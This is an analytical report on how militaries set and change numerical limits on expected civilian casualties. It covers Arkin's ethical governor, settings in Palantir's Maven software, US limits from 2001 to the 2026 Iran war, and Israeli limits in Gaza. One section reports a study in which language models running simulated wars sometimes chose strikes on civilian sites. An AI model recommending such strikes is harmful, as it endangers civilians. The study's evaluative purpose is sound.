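In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software for armed robots that would apply limits on civilian harm. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The software sat between the part of the robot that proposed an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

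The governor first compared the proposal with rules taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The attack could go ahead only if no rule prohibited it and at least one rule required it. The software then tried different weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions to find a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. If it found none, the robot held its fire. More harm was acceptable for targets of greater military importance. Arkin's group tried the idea in simulations, including one in which a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, where the rules forbid an attack.

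The simple filter accepts or rejects each target based on one estimate. Arkin's governor also searched for a less harmful way to carry out the attack, as the precautions rule requires, and its sliding scale resembles a set of limits for different classes of target. But people still had to decide how important each target was and how many deaths that importance could justify, and the governor could apply their numbers even if they were badly chosen.

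### Settings in Palantir's software

Some of the best public evidence about adjustable settings in current systems comes from Palantir, the American data company that built Maven's software platform. At an AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025, its engineers demonstrated a "collateral concern check", which searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian places near a proposed target. Palantir's *Collateral Concerns* describes such checks as a deliberate step before a commander approves an operation.

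The engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the user decides how far from the target to search, which data sets to search, and how many times to run the check during targeting. One data set, the global No Strike List of protected places, is required.

The search radius can affect whether an officer learns of a danger. A school 180 metres from the target appears in a search with a 200-metre radius but not in one with a 150-metre radius. But doubling the radius from 150 to 300 metres quadruples the area, so in an evenly built-up city the check would return about four times as many warnings, and a hurried officer might start to dismiss them.

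The choice of data sets matters because the No Strike List can be out of date. If it omits a school, as it may have done at Minab, a search of that list alone will not find the school at any radius. Palantir's engineers suggested adding phone locations, recent photographs and videos from social media, and reports from aid groups. Their software can also use AI to spot civilians passing through an area, and a user confirms or rejects each detection. These sources are more current than a fixed list, but they also have faults, as phone data did in Gaza.

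Running the check again shortly before the strike could detect people who arrived after the first search, but it takes time. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that works to reduce civilian casualties, described to the magazine "a tension" between the speed AI offers and the need to study the area thoroughly.

None of these three settings is a casualty limit. The check reports places where civilians might be, but somebody still has to estimate how many would die and decide whether that is acceptable. Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) comes closer to describing a limit. It advertises an application that manages "risk thresholds" along with objectives, authority and the assignment of weapons. The brochure does not define a risk threshold, so the term might cover expected civilian deaths or something else. Authorised users can set the approvals required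 for sensitive targets, and the application lists changes made to each target.

Palantir also publishes a data model for developers who write defence applications, which defines the types of record that the applications share. It is a general template, and a particular command may set up its system differently. Several of the records contain numbers that can work as filters:

- Palantir's *Target Selection Standard* has a maximum error in the target's location, in metres, and a limit in seconds on how old the intelligence may be. A command can set them separately for each type of target.
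- Palantir's *Target Priority* has a number for how urgently forces should attack each type of target.
- Palantir's *Attack Guidance* lists the effects that a command wants on each type of target, in order of priority, and the approved methods.

The age limit on intelligence could have a large effect on civilians. In the failed Israeli strike on the money changer in Gaza, the information was seven hours old. A limit of one hour (3,600 seconds) would have stopped that strike until someone checked again. The same limit would delay many strikes on targets that had not moved, so a command under pressure to attack faster has a reason to relax it.

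Under Palantir's *Targeting Area*, a command can draw a shape on a map and give that area its own priorities, selection standards, engagement authority and guidance on civilian harm. An officer could then change how the software handles every target of a given type in one city without changing the settings for another. Anyone reviewing a strike would need to know which area it fell in and what the settings were at the time.

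For civilian harm, Palantir's *Collateral Damage Assessment* includes an estimate of the damage, a confidence level and a time. The estimate is text, so software would have to convert it to a number before comparing it with a limit. Including the confidence level is sensible, because an officer who reads "4, low confidence" has more reason to ask for another look than one who reads only "4".

### Is there a casualty limit inside Maven?

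CSIS describes how a Maven user finds and attacks a target. AI models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user picks one, and the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares their time to reach the target, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

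This account mentions no control for a casualty limit, and no known public source shows one. That is only weak evidence that Maven lacks such a control, since it runs on classified networks and its makers have published only selected demonstrations. Palantir lists records called "Target Engagement Authority" and "Collateral Concern Guidance" in its data model, and either would be a natural place to store the limit. A command could also keep the limit out of the software and have an officer read the estimate, look up the limit in the rules of engagement and telephone a superior.

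Military commands can adjust how much of the targeting process needs a person. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), written for the defence publication Janes, describes conversations with Palantir staff about a system that passes a target straight to the weapon once a human approves it. In one example, the platform sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the United Kingdom, said that a human stays involved but the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military", within the law.

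With more automation, fewer people look at each civilian estimate before a strike. In American exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staffing and does not measure how often the smaller team makes mistakes.

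### Tests of language models

Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. CSIS reports that they can answer questions about the battlefield, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop plans. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions, and still did after a 2026 dispute between the company and the Pentagon over the terms of its use. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it.

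A language model that recommends targets may favour more or less harmful ones even if nobody has given it a casualty limit. Drinkall (2025) tested this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Each test simulated an air war among six invented countries, all run by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to bombing. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten in each of three scenarios based on the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

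Ten of the actions were strikes on civilian sites or on "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall gave each a simulated casualty value, the average toll of three real attacks from the previous ten years. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, with 10 for a power plant, 30 for a railway station and 86 for a refugee camp. Strikes on purely military targets had no casualty value, so a model's average measures how harmful its strikes on civilian and dual-use sites were, not how often it chose them.

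All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian sites:

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian site | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Strikes on civilian sites per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use sites per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
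| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

A simulation involves up to 252 choices, with six countries each choosing three actions per turn for 14 turns, so even LLaMA picked a civilian site less than 2 per cent of the time. Some of the differences between models could also be due to chance. Only LLaMA and Gemini had a statistically significant difference in the number of strikes on civilian sites, and the models did not differ significantly in how often they hit dual-use sites. The region made little difference to most results.

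Drinkall argues that choosing a model for military planning is in effect choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If the differences between models also appear in real planning tools, replacing one model with another could change which targets reach an officer, even with the same casualty limit and identification cut-off.

The casualty values also rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall treats this as a warning about using models over many rounds of planning. The models might have become more willing to harm civilians. But by the later turns the countries had been attacking one another for some time, and human players might have escalated too. Drinkall had no human players to compare them with.

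Half of the 30 actions the models could choose from were attacks, which Drinkall acknowledges may also have encouraged aggression. The models were public versions without military training, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The results show that models can behave differently in the same situation, but they are a poor guide to how a model in use in late 2026 would behave.

A casualty limit could stop some of these choices. A limit of 20 on Drinkall's menu would allow strikes on a bridge, a telecoms hub, a power plant and a port (value 19), and would refer the railway station and all five civilian sites to a superior. But it would refer the hospital only because Drinkall gave it a value of 210. A nearly empty clinic with an estimate of 4 would pass, although attacking it would be just as unlawful if it had no military use. A system that uses a model to suggest targets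 therefore needs a separate check that each one is a military objective.

Researchers can also test whether models refuse illegal orders. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that did this with targeting orders. Refusal tests are easier to score than a simulated war, but they show little about how models handle orders that might be lawful. A model could refuse every order to bomb a hospital and still recommend the most harmful of three ways to attack a rocket depot.

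## Who has set the limits for United States and coalition strikes?

In American operations, the President or the Secretary of Defense sets the casualty limit. If neither does, the regional commander may set one, according to the 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. The limit is normally secret, so past values are known mainly from leaked orders, declassified investigations and officers who talked to reporters, and these sources often disagree.

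### The missed strike on Mullah Omar

Before September 2001, American forces did not discuss a numerical limit as such. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that proportionality was "largely a judgment call", made by the regional commander or sometimes a pilot or tank crew.

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, Gersten was a major running the cell that operated Predator drones. An armed CIA Predator found Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, walking out of his house in Kandahar to his car with four people around him. Chuck Wald, the general in charge of the region's air forces, wanted to attack. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four were civilians. Gersten answered that his team had been watching Omar for three days and that the four were bodyguards, but he could not prove it. Wald held fire, Omar drove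 away and the Americans lost him. Afghan officials said in 2015 that he had died of tuberculosis two years earlier.

Gersten traced the casualty limit to the drone, because its video reached many screens at once and people other than the commander had time to look and object. Several months after the missed strike, Central Command held a conference to agree on a "predetermined set of numbers". Gersten said these were mainly for use against lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit was six and four people were near the target, a commander could go ahead without anyone settling who they were, because even four civilians would be within the limit.

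On this account, the limit began as a way to get strikes approved faster, although people now usually describe it as a safeguard. The account comes from an officer who had argued for the attack and was recalling events many years later, and others at the conference may have had different aims. But a limit does serve both purposes, because a commander can cite it to answer objections to strikes that fall below it and has to ask for approval for those above it.

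### Thirty in Iraq, or twenty-nine

Defense Daily reports that the conference led to a limit of 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A New York Times report from that July, carried in Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*, said that air commanders needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, for each strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Human Rights Watch gave the same threshold. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the invasion, put the threshold one lower. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes him as saying that up to 29 deaths in a strike against Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but that 30 had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

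A later order probably explains the difference. *Consolidated ROE* (2005), a leaked set of secret rules for the American-led division in Baghdad, requires the Secretary's approval when planners estimate civilian casualties "at 30 or greater", so commanders in Iraq could approve estimates of up to 29 themselves. The order cites a Central Command policy on damage estimation from March 2003, so the same wording may have applied during the invasion. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, by contrast, a strike is referred to a higher authority only if its estimate exceeds the NCV, so an NCV of 30 would not require referral for an estimate of exactly 30.

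The leaked order also required the Secretary's approval for some strikes with casualty estimates below 30. Approval was needed if a strike would significantly affect the first category of protected sites, if hitting a dual-use facility would seriously affect the population, or if there were known human shields close to the target. In the order, the 10 per cent is the chance of any collateral damage from blast, debris or fragments, and the 30 is a separate estimate. The Washington Times (2008) combined the two figures, summarising the rule as a 10 per cent chance of causing 30 or more casualties.

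Another version of the figure is a mistake. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces a question that Senator John Kerry put to the Pentagon that year. The question cites the New York Times for the claim that Rumsfeld approved over 50 strikes expected to kill up to 50 civilians each. The report that Dawn carried gives 50 as the number of strikes and 30 as the number of deaths. Kerry asked whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan and who signed off on such strikes, but the published record of the hearing gives the answer as "(DELETED)".

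### From the strike commander to the President

Under the Baghdad rules in 2005, the expected civilian harm determined who could approve a planned strike on a building used by insurgents. Separate rules covered troops under fire and urgent targets.

| Situation | Who could approve the strike |
|---|---|
| Troops in contact with the enemy | The commander on the scene |
| No collateral damage expected | A brigade commander using the brigade's own weapons, except rocket artillery and fixed-wing aircraft; a division commander using any weapon |
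| "Low" collateral damage | The commander of the multinational corps in Iraq |
| "High" collateral damage | The Secretary of Defense |
| "High" collateral damage, listed urgent target, no time to reach the Secretary | The head of Central Command, its director of operations, or the commander of the multinational force in Iraq |

In urgent cases, some of the most dangerous decisions went back to lower levels of command. A strike on a building that was expected to cause 40 casualties needed Rumsfeld's approval, but a general in Baghdad could approve a strike with the same expected casualties if the target was a terrorist who was about to leave.

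The labels "low" and "high" also depended on the limit. When the limit was 30, a strike expected to cause 29 casualties could count as "low" collateral damage. The 2015 instruction keeps the labels but ties them to the NCV in force, so under an NCV of zero, a single expected casualty makes a strike "high". An officer who reads only the label in a summary cannot tell how many people are at risk.

According to Defense Daily, the levels of authority in the campaign against Islamic State a decade later were, from lowest to highest, the strike commander, the commander of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the Secretary of Defense and the President.

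### Conflicting numbers for Afghanistan

Adams gives an NCV of 1 for Afghanistan in 2009. It was as low as 1 during the later increase in American troops there, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. But a recently retired officer quoted in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) said it was 9 in 2010 and had been as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop increase that began in 2007.

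One possible reason is that the limit varied with the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, so two officers could correctly remember different limits from the same war.

Reporters also use the same term for both an estimate of the civilians near a target and a limit on permitted casualties. Military Times explains the "non-combatant value" as a property of the target, so a machine-gun post in the desert has a value of zero. Elsewhere the article describes areas where "up to 10" casualties are permitted, which is a limit. The retired officer's 9 and 26 could be either. If they were estimates, they are counts of civilians near certain targets and don't show what commanders could approve.

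The difference between zero and one may only be wording. Adams gives 1 for Afghanistan in 2009 but also writes that the NCV there could be as low as zero. If the Afghan order was worded like the Baghdad one, with "1 or greater" in place of "30 or greater", any expected casualty would have sent the decision to a higher level. Under the 2015 instruction, that would be an NCV of zero. None of these accounts quotes the Afghan order, so this is a guess.

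The sources all put the Afghan limit well below the 30 civilian casualties used in Iraq in 2003. Commanders in Afghanistan needed the population's support, and some of their rules were stricter than a low numerical limit. Adams describes a 2010 order from General David Petraeus that prohibited commanders from firing on any target before establishing that no civilians were present.

### Zero against Islamic State

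The United States began bombing Islamic State in August 2014 with a limit of zero civilian casualties for most targets. "We ran zero for the longest time," Gersten said. After the bombing spread to Syria that September, American officers located seven buildings in Raqqa that the group used as headquarters. They did not attack the buildings, a retired officer told Military Times, because an attack would have killed or wounded people nearby.

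A declassified investigation of a March 2015 strike on a checkpoint at Hatra in northern Iraq also records a limit of zero ("NCV = 0"). The strike probably killed four civilians, one of them a child. The limit applies to the casualties that planners expect, so these deaths do not by themselves show that anyone broke it, although BuzzFeed News describes the strike as a violation.

Defense Daily dates the loosening of the rules to the end of 2016, but Military Times had reported a loosening that April. Six defence officials told Military Times that since autumn 2015 the Pentagon had given Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign, more authority to approve strikes that might kill civilians. Central Command had previously decided on the riskier ones. Commanders could now accept up to 10 civilian casualties in several areas. An area might be as small as a city block, and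 the permission might last a few hours. The White House still had to approve the riskiest missions. BuzzFeed News cites other reports that put the limit in Iraq at 5.

The dates differ because the rules changed more than once. In December 2016, according to The Cipher Brief, Central Command allowed Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who then led the campaign, to delegate approval of certain strikes to lower levels of command. Officials did not announce a new numerical limit on civilian casualties.

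Both times, officials denied that they had become more willing to kill civilians. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, said of the earlier change, "This does not translate to more civilian casualties," according to The New Arab's *US relax rules on bombing IS in civilian areas*. Townsend called the later changes "relatively minor adjustments".

Delegation can still raise a limit without anyone changing a number. If a one-star general may now approve strikes that used to need a three-star general's approval, the one-star general's limit has gone up. The Cipher Brief defends the change by arguing that junior commanders must still obey the law, and that Townsend could take the authority back if he disagreed with how they used it. It also quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, according to which senior commanders have a better understanding of what an attack would gain and more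 resources for taking precautions. Delegation gives up some of these advantages so that strikes can be approved faster.

Townsend was speaking after a strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017. An American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A more senior officer with the information the general had would probably have approved the strike too.

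### Requests that nobody refused

Gersten was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the campaign against Islamic State. When he expected a strike to exceed the limit, he would call MacFarland and say he needed an NCV of 14 or 15. MacFarland eventually told him to ask Central Command instead. Gersten then woke its head, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night. Gersten told Defense Daily that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he saw best. Gersten took this to mean that he should judge proportionality himself.

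The record was similar during the invasion of Iraq, when commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold and Rumsfeld approved them all. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider, called this approval "pretty much pro forma".

Gersten's "100 times out of 100" is a figure of speech, but the number given for Rumsfeld's approvals is a count. It shows that he was unlikely to refuse often, but he may have been willing to refuse occasionally. If his chance of refusing each request had been 6 per cent, independently of the others, he would still have approved 50 in a row about one time in 20.

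A limit can also prevent strikes even when no request is refused. An officer who needs a four-star general's approval may drop a strike with a weak case, wait for the street to empty or choose a smaller bomb that brings the casualty estimate under the limit. Rumsfeld approved about one in 400 of the roughly 20,000 strikes in that war. Nobody has published how many others planners changed or abandoned to avoid asking for approval, though the headquarters in Raqqa suggest that there were some.

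Escalation may therefore have discouraged some strikes, even though it did not work as a review. Gersten said that Austin "never questioned me" and handed the decision back to the person who had asked for it. He also said that discussions could take hours when there was time. This suggests that planned strikes got more scrutiny than urgent ones, but Military Times reports that the vast majority of strikes in Iraq and Syria were against targets that came up at short notice.

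### Caveats and vetoes in a coalition

Countries that fight alongside the United States do not have to adopt its limit. The Baghdad rules let coalition forces set stricter rules under "national caveats", the conditions a government puts on the use of its own troops. Commanders dealt with conflicts between the rules case by case. BuzzFeed News reported that in the war against Islamic State, special forces, American airstrikes and coalition airstrikes could all have different limits.

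A national caveat binds only the country that makes it. Suppose the American limit is 10 expected civilian casualties and a partner's limit is zero. The partner's pilots cannot attack a target with an estimate of four, but the headquarters can assign that target to an American crew. The partner's limit then keeps its own forces out of the strike without making the civilians any safer.

A host country's veto is stronger because it applies to every aircraft. In 2017 the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, said that a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer both had to approve each strike. If the coalition followed that procedure on 17 March, two officers approved the strike in Mosul. A second approval does little to protect civilians when both officers have the same wrong information about who is in the building.

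Allies may also differ in how much weight they give the estimate. French doctrine, in CICDE's *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), presents damage estimation as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". Used this way, an estimate informs the commander's decision but does not automatically send it to someone else. Under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, commanders similarly should not use the method as the "sole justification" for delaying an attack on a lawful target, but the American system still attached a limit to the estimate.

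### Why the Pentagon dropped the number

The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018 and described their removal as one of the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful", but gave no figures. Since the Pentagon considers it impractical to compile such statistics even for its estimation software, it is hard to see how it measured the effect of NCVs.

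Howard's explanation fits Gersten's experience. If superiors grant every request, the limit adds a telephone call and a delay. Gersten also objected more broadly that a number chosen in advance cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat. He argued that commanders, unlike lawyers, spend their careers learning to make such decisions and live with the consequences.

David Deptula, the retired air commander, objected that the limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State "the gift of time", which it could use to commit more atrocities. He also argued that fighters would surround themselves with civilians if the law prohibited every attack expected to kill one. A former senior official told BuzzFeed News that announcing a zero-casualty policy encourages the same behaviour. These are good reasons not to announce a limit of zero, but they are weaker arguments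 against a secret limit of 5 or 10, or one that rises for more important targets.

Sarah Holewinski, the former adviser to the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep a numerical limit because it forced commanders to discuss civilian deaths in advance. Chris Woods of Airwars argued that people who fight from the air need a check because they are too cut off from the population to notice when things are going wrong. He also believed lower limits led to fewer civilian deaths. He said he might have been more relaxed about removing the limit if the military had properly compared its estimates with the results.

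Garlasco argued that there is little point in comparing a civilian casualty estimate with a limit if nobody can trust the estimate. When he chose targets in Iraq in 2003, he relied on old census figures. But a commander who weighs proportionality without a limit has to use the same estimate, so dropping the limit doesn't make the estimate any better and means that a second person may no longer check it.

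After 2018, the rules of engagement could still require more senior approval as expected casualties rose, but the doctrine no longer had a standard name for the threshold. Garlasco said that "civilian harm mitigation" had replaced the NCV. He meant a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and compensation, with lessons used in the next round of training. The Pentagon launched such a programme in 2022 and issued a department-wide policy in December 2023, as Myers (2023) reported in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*.

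This approach could also protect civilians in strikes where estimated civilian casualties fall below any limit. But planning and training do not establish when an officer should stop during an operation and call a superior.

### Looser authority since 2025

Pete Hegseth signed a directive early in his tenure as Secretary of Defense that eased restrictions on airstrikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026). American forces then fought the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen aligned with Iran, for about two months in the spring of 2025. General Alex Grynkewich, the Joint Staff's director for operations, said at the time that the President had delegated authority through Hegseth to the operational commander. He said this allowed a faster pace, and that American forces were also attacking "a much broader set of targets" than before.

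*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who described how the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target. The administration also ended the civilian harm programme in 2025.

Hegseth described the rules for the 2026 war with Iran in similar terms. On 2 March, two days after the first strikes, he promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Later that week he said that American forces had "maximum authorities granted personally by the president and yours truly" (Savage, *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*). As evidence grew that an American missile had hit the school in Minab, he still spoke of "maximum authority" but began to emphasise precautions, and said that no nation took more of them.

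"Maximum authorities" could mean a higher casualty limit, approval by more junior officers, more kinds of target or a lower standard of proof that a target is military. Grynkewich's account of Yemen supports two of these meanings, approval by more junior officers and more kinds of target. Savage argues that the standard of proof matters most for Minab, where the issue is how strictly the rules required officers to verify what the building was.

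*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500. The Secretary of Defense could not have reviewed that many one by one, so some delegation was unavoidable.

On 26 May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a memo to his forces that protecting civilians is "embedded in how we plan, how we target, and how we fight", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). He wrote that at every level, from the campaign plan to the individual decision, they must attack only lawful military objectives and exercise judgement before using their weapons. He added that the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality". His spokesman described the memo as one of many general reminders.

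The passages that Breaking Defense quotes restate legal duties and appeal to professional pride. They do not give a numerical limit on civilian casualties or change who may approve a strike. An officer who expected a strike to cause 12 civilian casualties could not tell from these passages whether to seek higher approval.

Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep the civilian harm programme, but he cut it, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. They added that a partial restoration was possible. In September, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

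Savage, the Washington Examiner and Breaking Defense give no numerical casualty limit for the Iran war, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. The Pentagon has traditionally classified these numbers, and the investigation that recorded "NCV = 0" at Hatra became public about eight months after the strike. The rules for a particular operation could also contain a number even though general doctrine no longer does.

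## Who set the limits in Gaza, and how did they change?

The Israeli military's high command set the casualty limits in Gaza. For the first month of the war, it let mid-ranking officers approve strikes they expected to kill up to 20 civilians. The public knows more about these limits than about American limits in the 2026 war with Iran because Israeli soldiers talked to reporters. The New York Times investigation by Kingsley reconstructs the orders from interviews and dozens of military records. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an earlier article in the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, describes how intelligence officers applied the limits. It is based on testimony from six officers who served in the war. The Israeli military disputes parts of both reports.

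### The order of 7 October

Israeli procedure has four levels of risk, which allow up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 expected civilian deaths per strike. In earlier campaigns against Hamas, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. According to The Jerusalem Post, they could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and rarely ten.

Israel's high command made 20 civilian casualties the standard limit at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) describes the order as a direct response to that morning's attacks, which killed about 1,200 people.

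The order also widened the range of targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, rocket launchers and arms depots, but officers could now also attack the lowest-ranking fighters and minor military sites. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that, as a result, the military could bomb an ordinary fighter at home among relatives and neighbours instead of waiting until the fighter was alone outside.

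Neither change would have had the same effect alone. A longer list of junior fighters would have led to few strikes on family homes if the limit had been zero. Under the old list, a limit of 20 would have applied to far fewer people, and many of them were commanders for whom officers could already have sought an exception.

Mid-ranking officers still needed a senior commander's approval if the target was near a sensitive site such as a school or clinic. Senior commanders regularly gave it, according to Common Dreams' *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza*.

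A senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. The Israel Defense Forces gave a similar reason in a statement the day after the investigation appeared (IDF, 2024). The military cited the scale of the threat, the urgency of repelling the invasion, Hamas's presence among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza, and said that such factors affect the military advantage expected from each strike.

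If a limit reflects how the military weighs a strike's value against civilian deaths, this explanation implies that each fighter had become more valuable as a target. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 for the same fighter means that the military either valued the strike four times as highly or gave each civilian death a quarter of its former weight. The explanation is easiest to accept for the first days, when killing a fighter could stop an attack on an Israeli village. It is harder to accept for a junior fighter asleep at home three weeks later, though by then the military aimed to destroy Hamas as a whole.

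### Five hundred a day, for two days

Late on 8 October, the high command issued another order, under which strikes on Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described this to Kingsley as a precaution that would cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, the co-author of *On Target*, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might instead read it as a quota to fill. The high command removed the cap two days after issuing the order.

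The daily cap of 500 expected civilian deaths could have stopped many strikes that the limit of 20 per strike allowed. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, or about 610 a day. If the average strike used two munitions, a figure invented for illustration, there were about 305 strikes a day. The cap would have held the average estimate to about 1.6 civilian deaths per strike, while the limit of 20 alone would have permitted up to 6,100 expected deaths a day. Nothing suggests that estimates ever came near that total, since many strikes had low ones, but after 10 October no order capped the daily total.

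The two days also show how quickly a setting can change in a war. A researcher who saw only the order of 8 October or only the rules of 11 October would not know that the high command had tried a daily cap and then dropped it.

### November and January

On 5 November 2023 the high command halved the limit for attacks on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. Officers now needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in such an attack. By late January 2024 they needed special permission for almost all deadly strikes, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Those strikes may have been excepted only because they already had their own approval procedure.

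| Period | What mid-ranking officers could approve | What needed higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza campaigns | Often 0 expected civilian deaths, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 | Ranks not public |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20, including for the lowest-ranking fighters | Higher estimates; targets near schools, clinics and similar sites |
| From 5 November 2023 | Up to 10 for low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat | Higher estimates for those fighters |
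| From late January 2024 | Few deadly strikes | Almost all deadly strikes |

The limit of 20 therefore applied to all junior fighters for 29 days. The November order was in force for less than three of the seven weeks of heaviest bombing. Even under that order, an officer who judged that a particular fighter threatened troops could still apply the limit of 20.

The January change could have been stricter than a halving or hardly stricter at all, depending on how often superiors gave permission. If they often refused, few strikes that endangered civilians would have gone ahead. If they approved nearly every request, as Rumsfeld did in 2003, the change would mainly have delayed strikes. Reuters reported that the rules remained far more permissive than before the war, which suggests that superiors kept approving strikes that the prewar rules would have stopped.

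Even defenders of the military accept the outline of this history. In The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, Charles Wald, the retired general who held fire on Mullah Omar in 2001, and the law professor Geoffrey Corn write that Israel let tactical commanders approve strikes with higher expected casualties early in the campaign. They also cite the tightening in November. They consider the change normal for a ground campaign of up to five divisions, and see it as a sign of restraint that Israel kept any limits.

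### Strikes expected to endanger more than 100

Strikes expected to endanger more than 20 civilians went up the chain of command. Four officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians.

The officers who spoke to Abraham said the military accepted more civilian deaths when the target was more senior. They said it accepted about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in October 2023, and more than 100 to kill Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander, that December. The November tightening, about a month before Farhat's case, applied only to low-ranking fighters.

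The military denied this in a detailed reply on 26 January 2025 (IDF, 2025). It wrote that it had never authorised an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people when the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". The military also acknowledged attacking high-ranking figures who were operating from important military infrastructure with lower-ranking fighters, "despite the possibility of multiple casualties".

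Both accounts could be true of the same strike. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp, and three officers told Kingsley that the target, Ibrahim Biari, was one of the people for whom commanders accepted more than 100 deaths. Lawfare notes that the military published details of its objective in Jabalia, which it rarely did. The military said it had also hit fighters with Biari and the tunnels beneath the buildings. An officer who remembers the strike as an attempt to kill Biari would say it aimed at "a single Hamas commander", while a spokesman who counts the fighters and tunnels as targets would say it did not.

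The denial is harder to reconcile with what the officers said about Farhat and Nofal, unless those strikes also had wider objectives. The target files would settle the question, but the military has not published them.

Some estimates of civilian casualties may have been high because the military did not know exactly where its target was. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an investigation republished by AURDIP, a French academics' association, describes attempts to kill commanders in tunnels without knowing their precise location. Bunker-busting bombs release carbon monoxide, which can kill people in a tunnel hundreds of metres from the explosion. The bombing brought down several apartment buildings on their occupants without warning. If a commander could be under any of four buildings and the military bombs all four, the estimate covers the residents of all four, though the target is still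 one commander.

### Fifteen, five and twenty

The officers who spoke to Abraham remembered a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for junior fighters. One, whom Abraham calls B., said it was 15 in the first week, though officers hardly counted who was in a house at that time. The limit then dropped to five. B. said this made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Superiors later raised the limit again.

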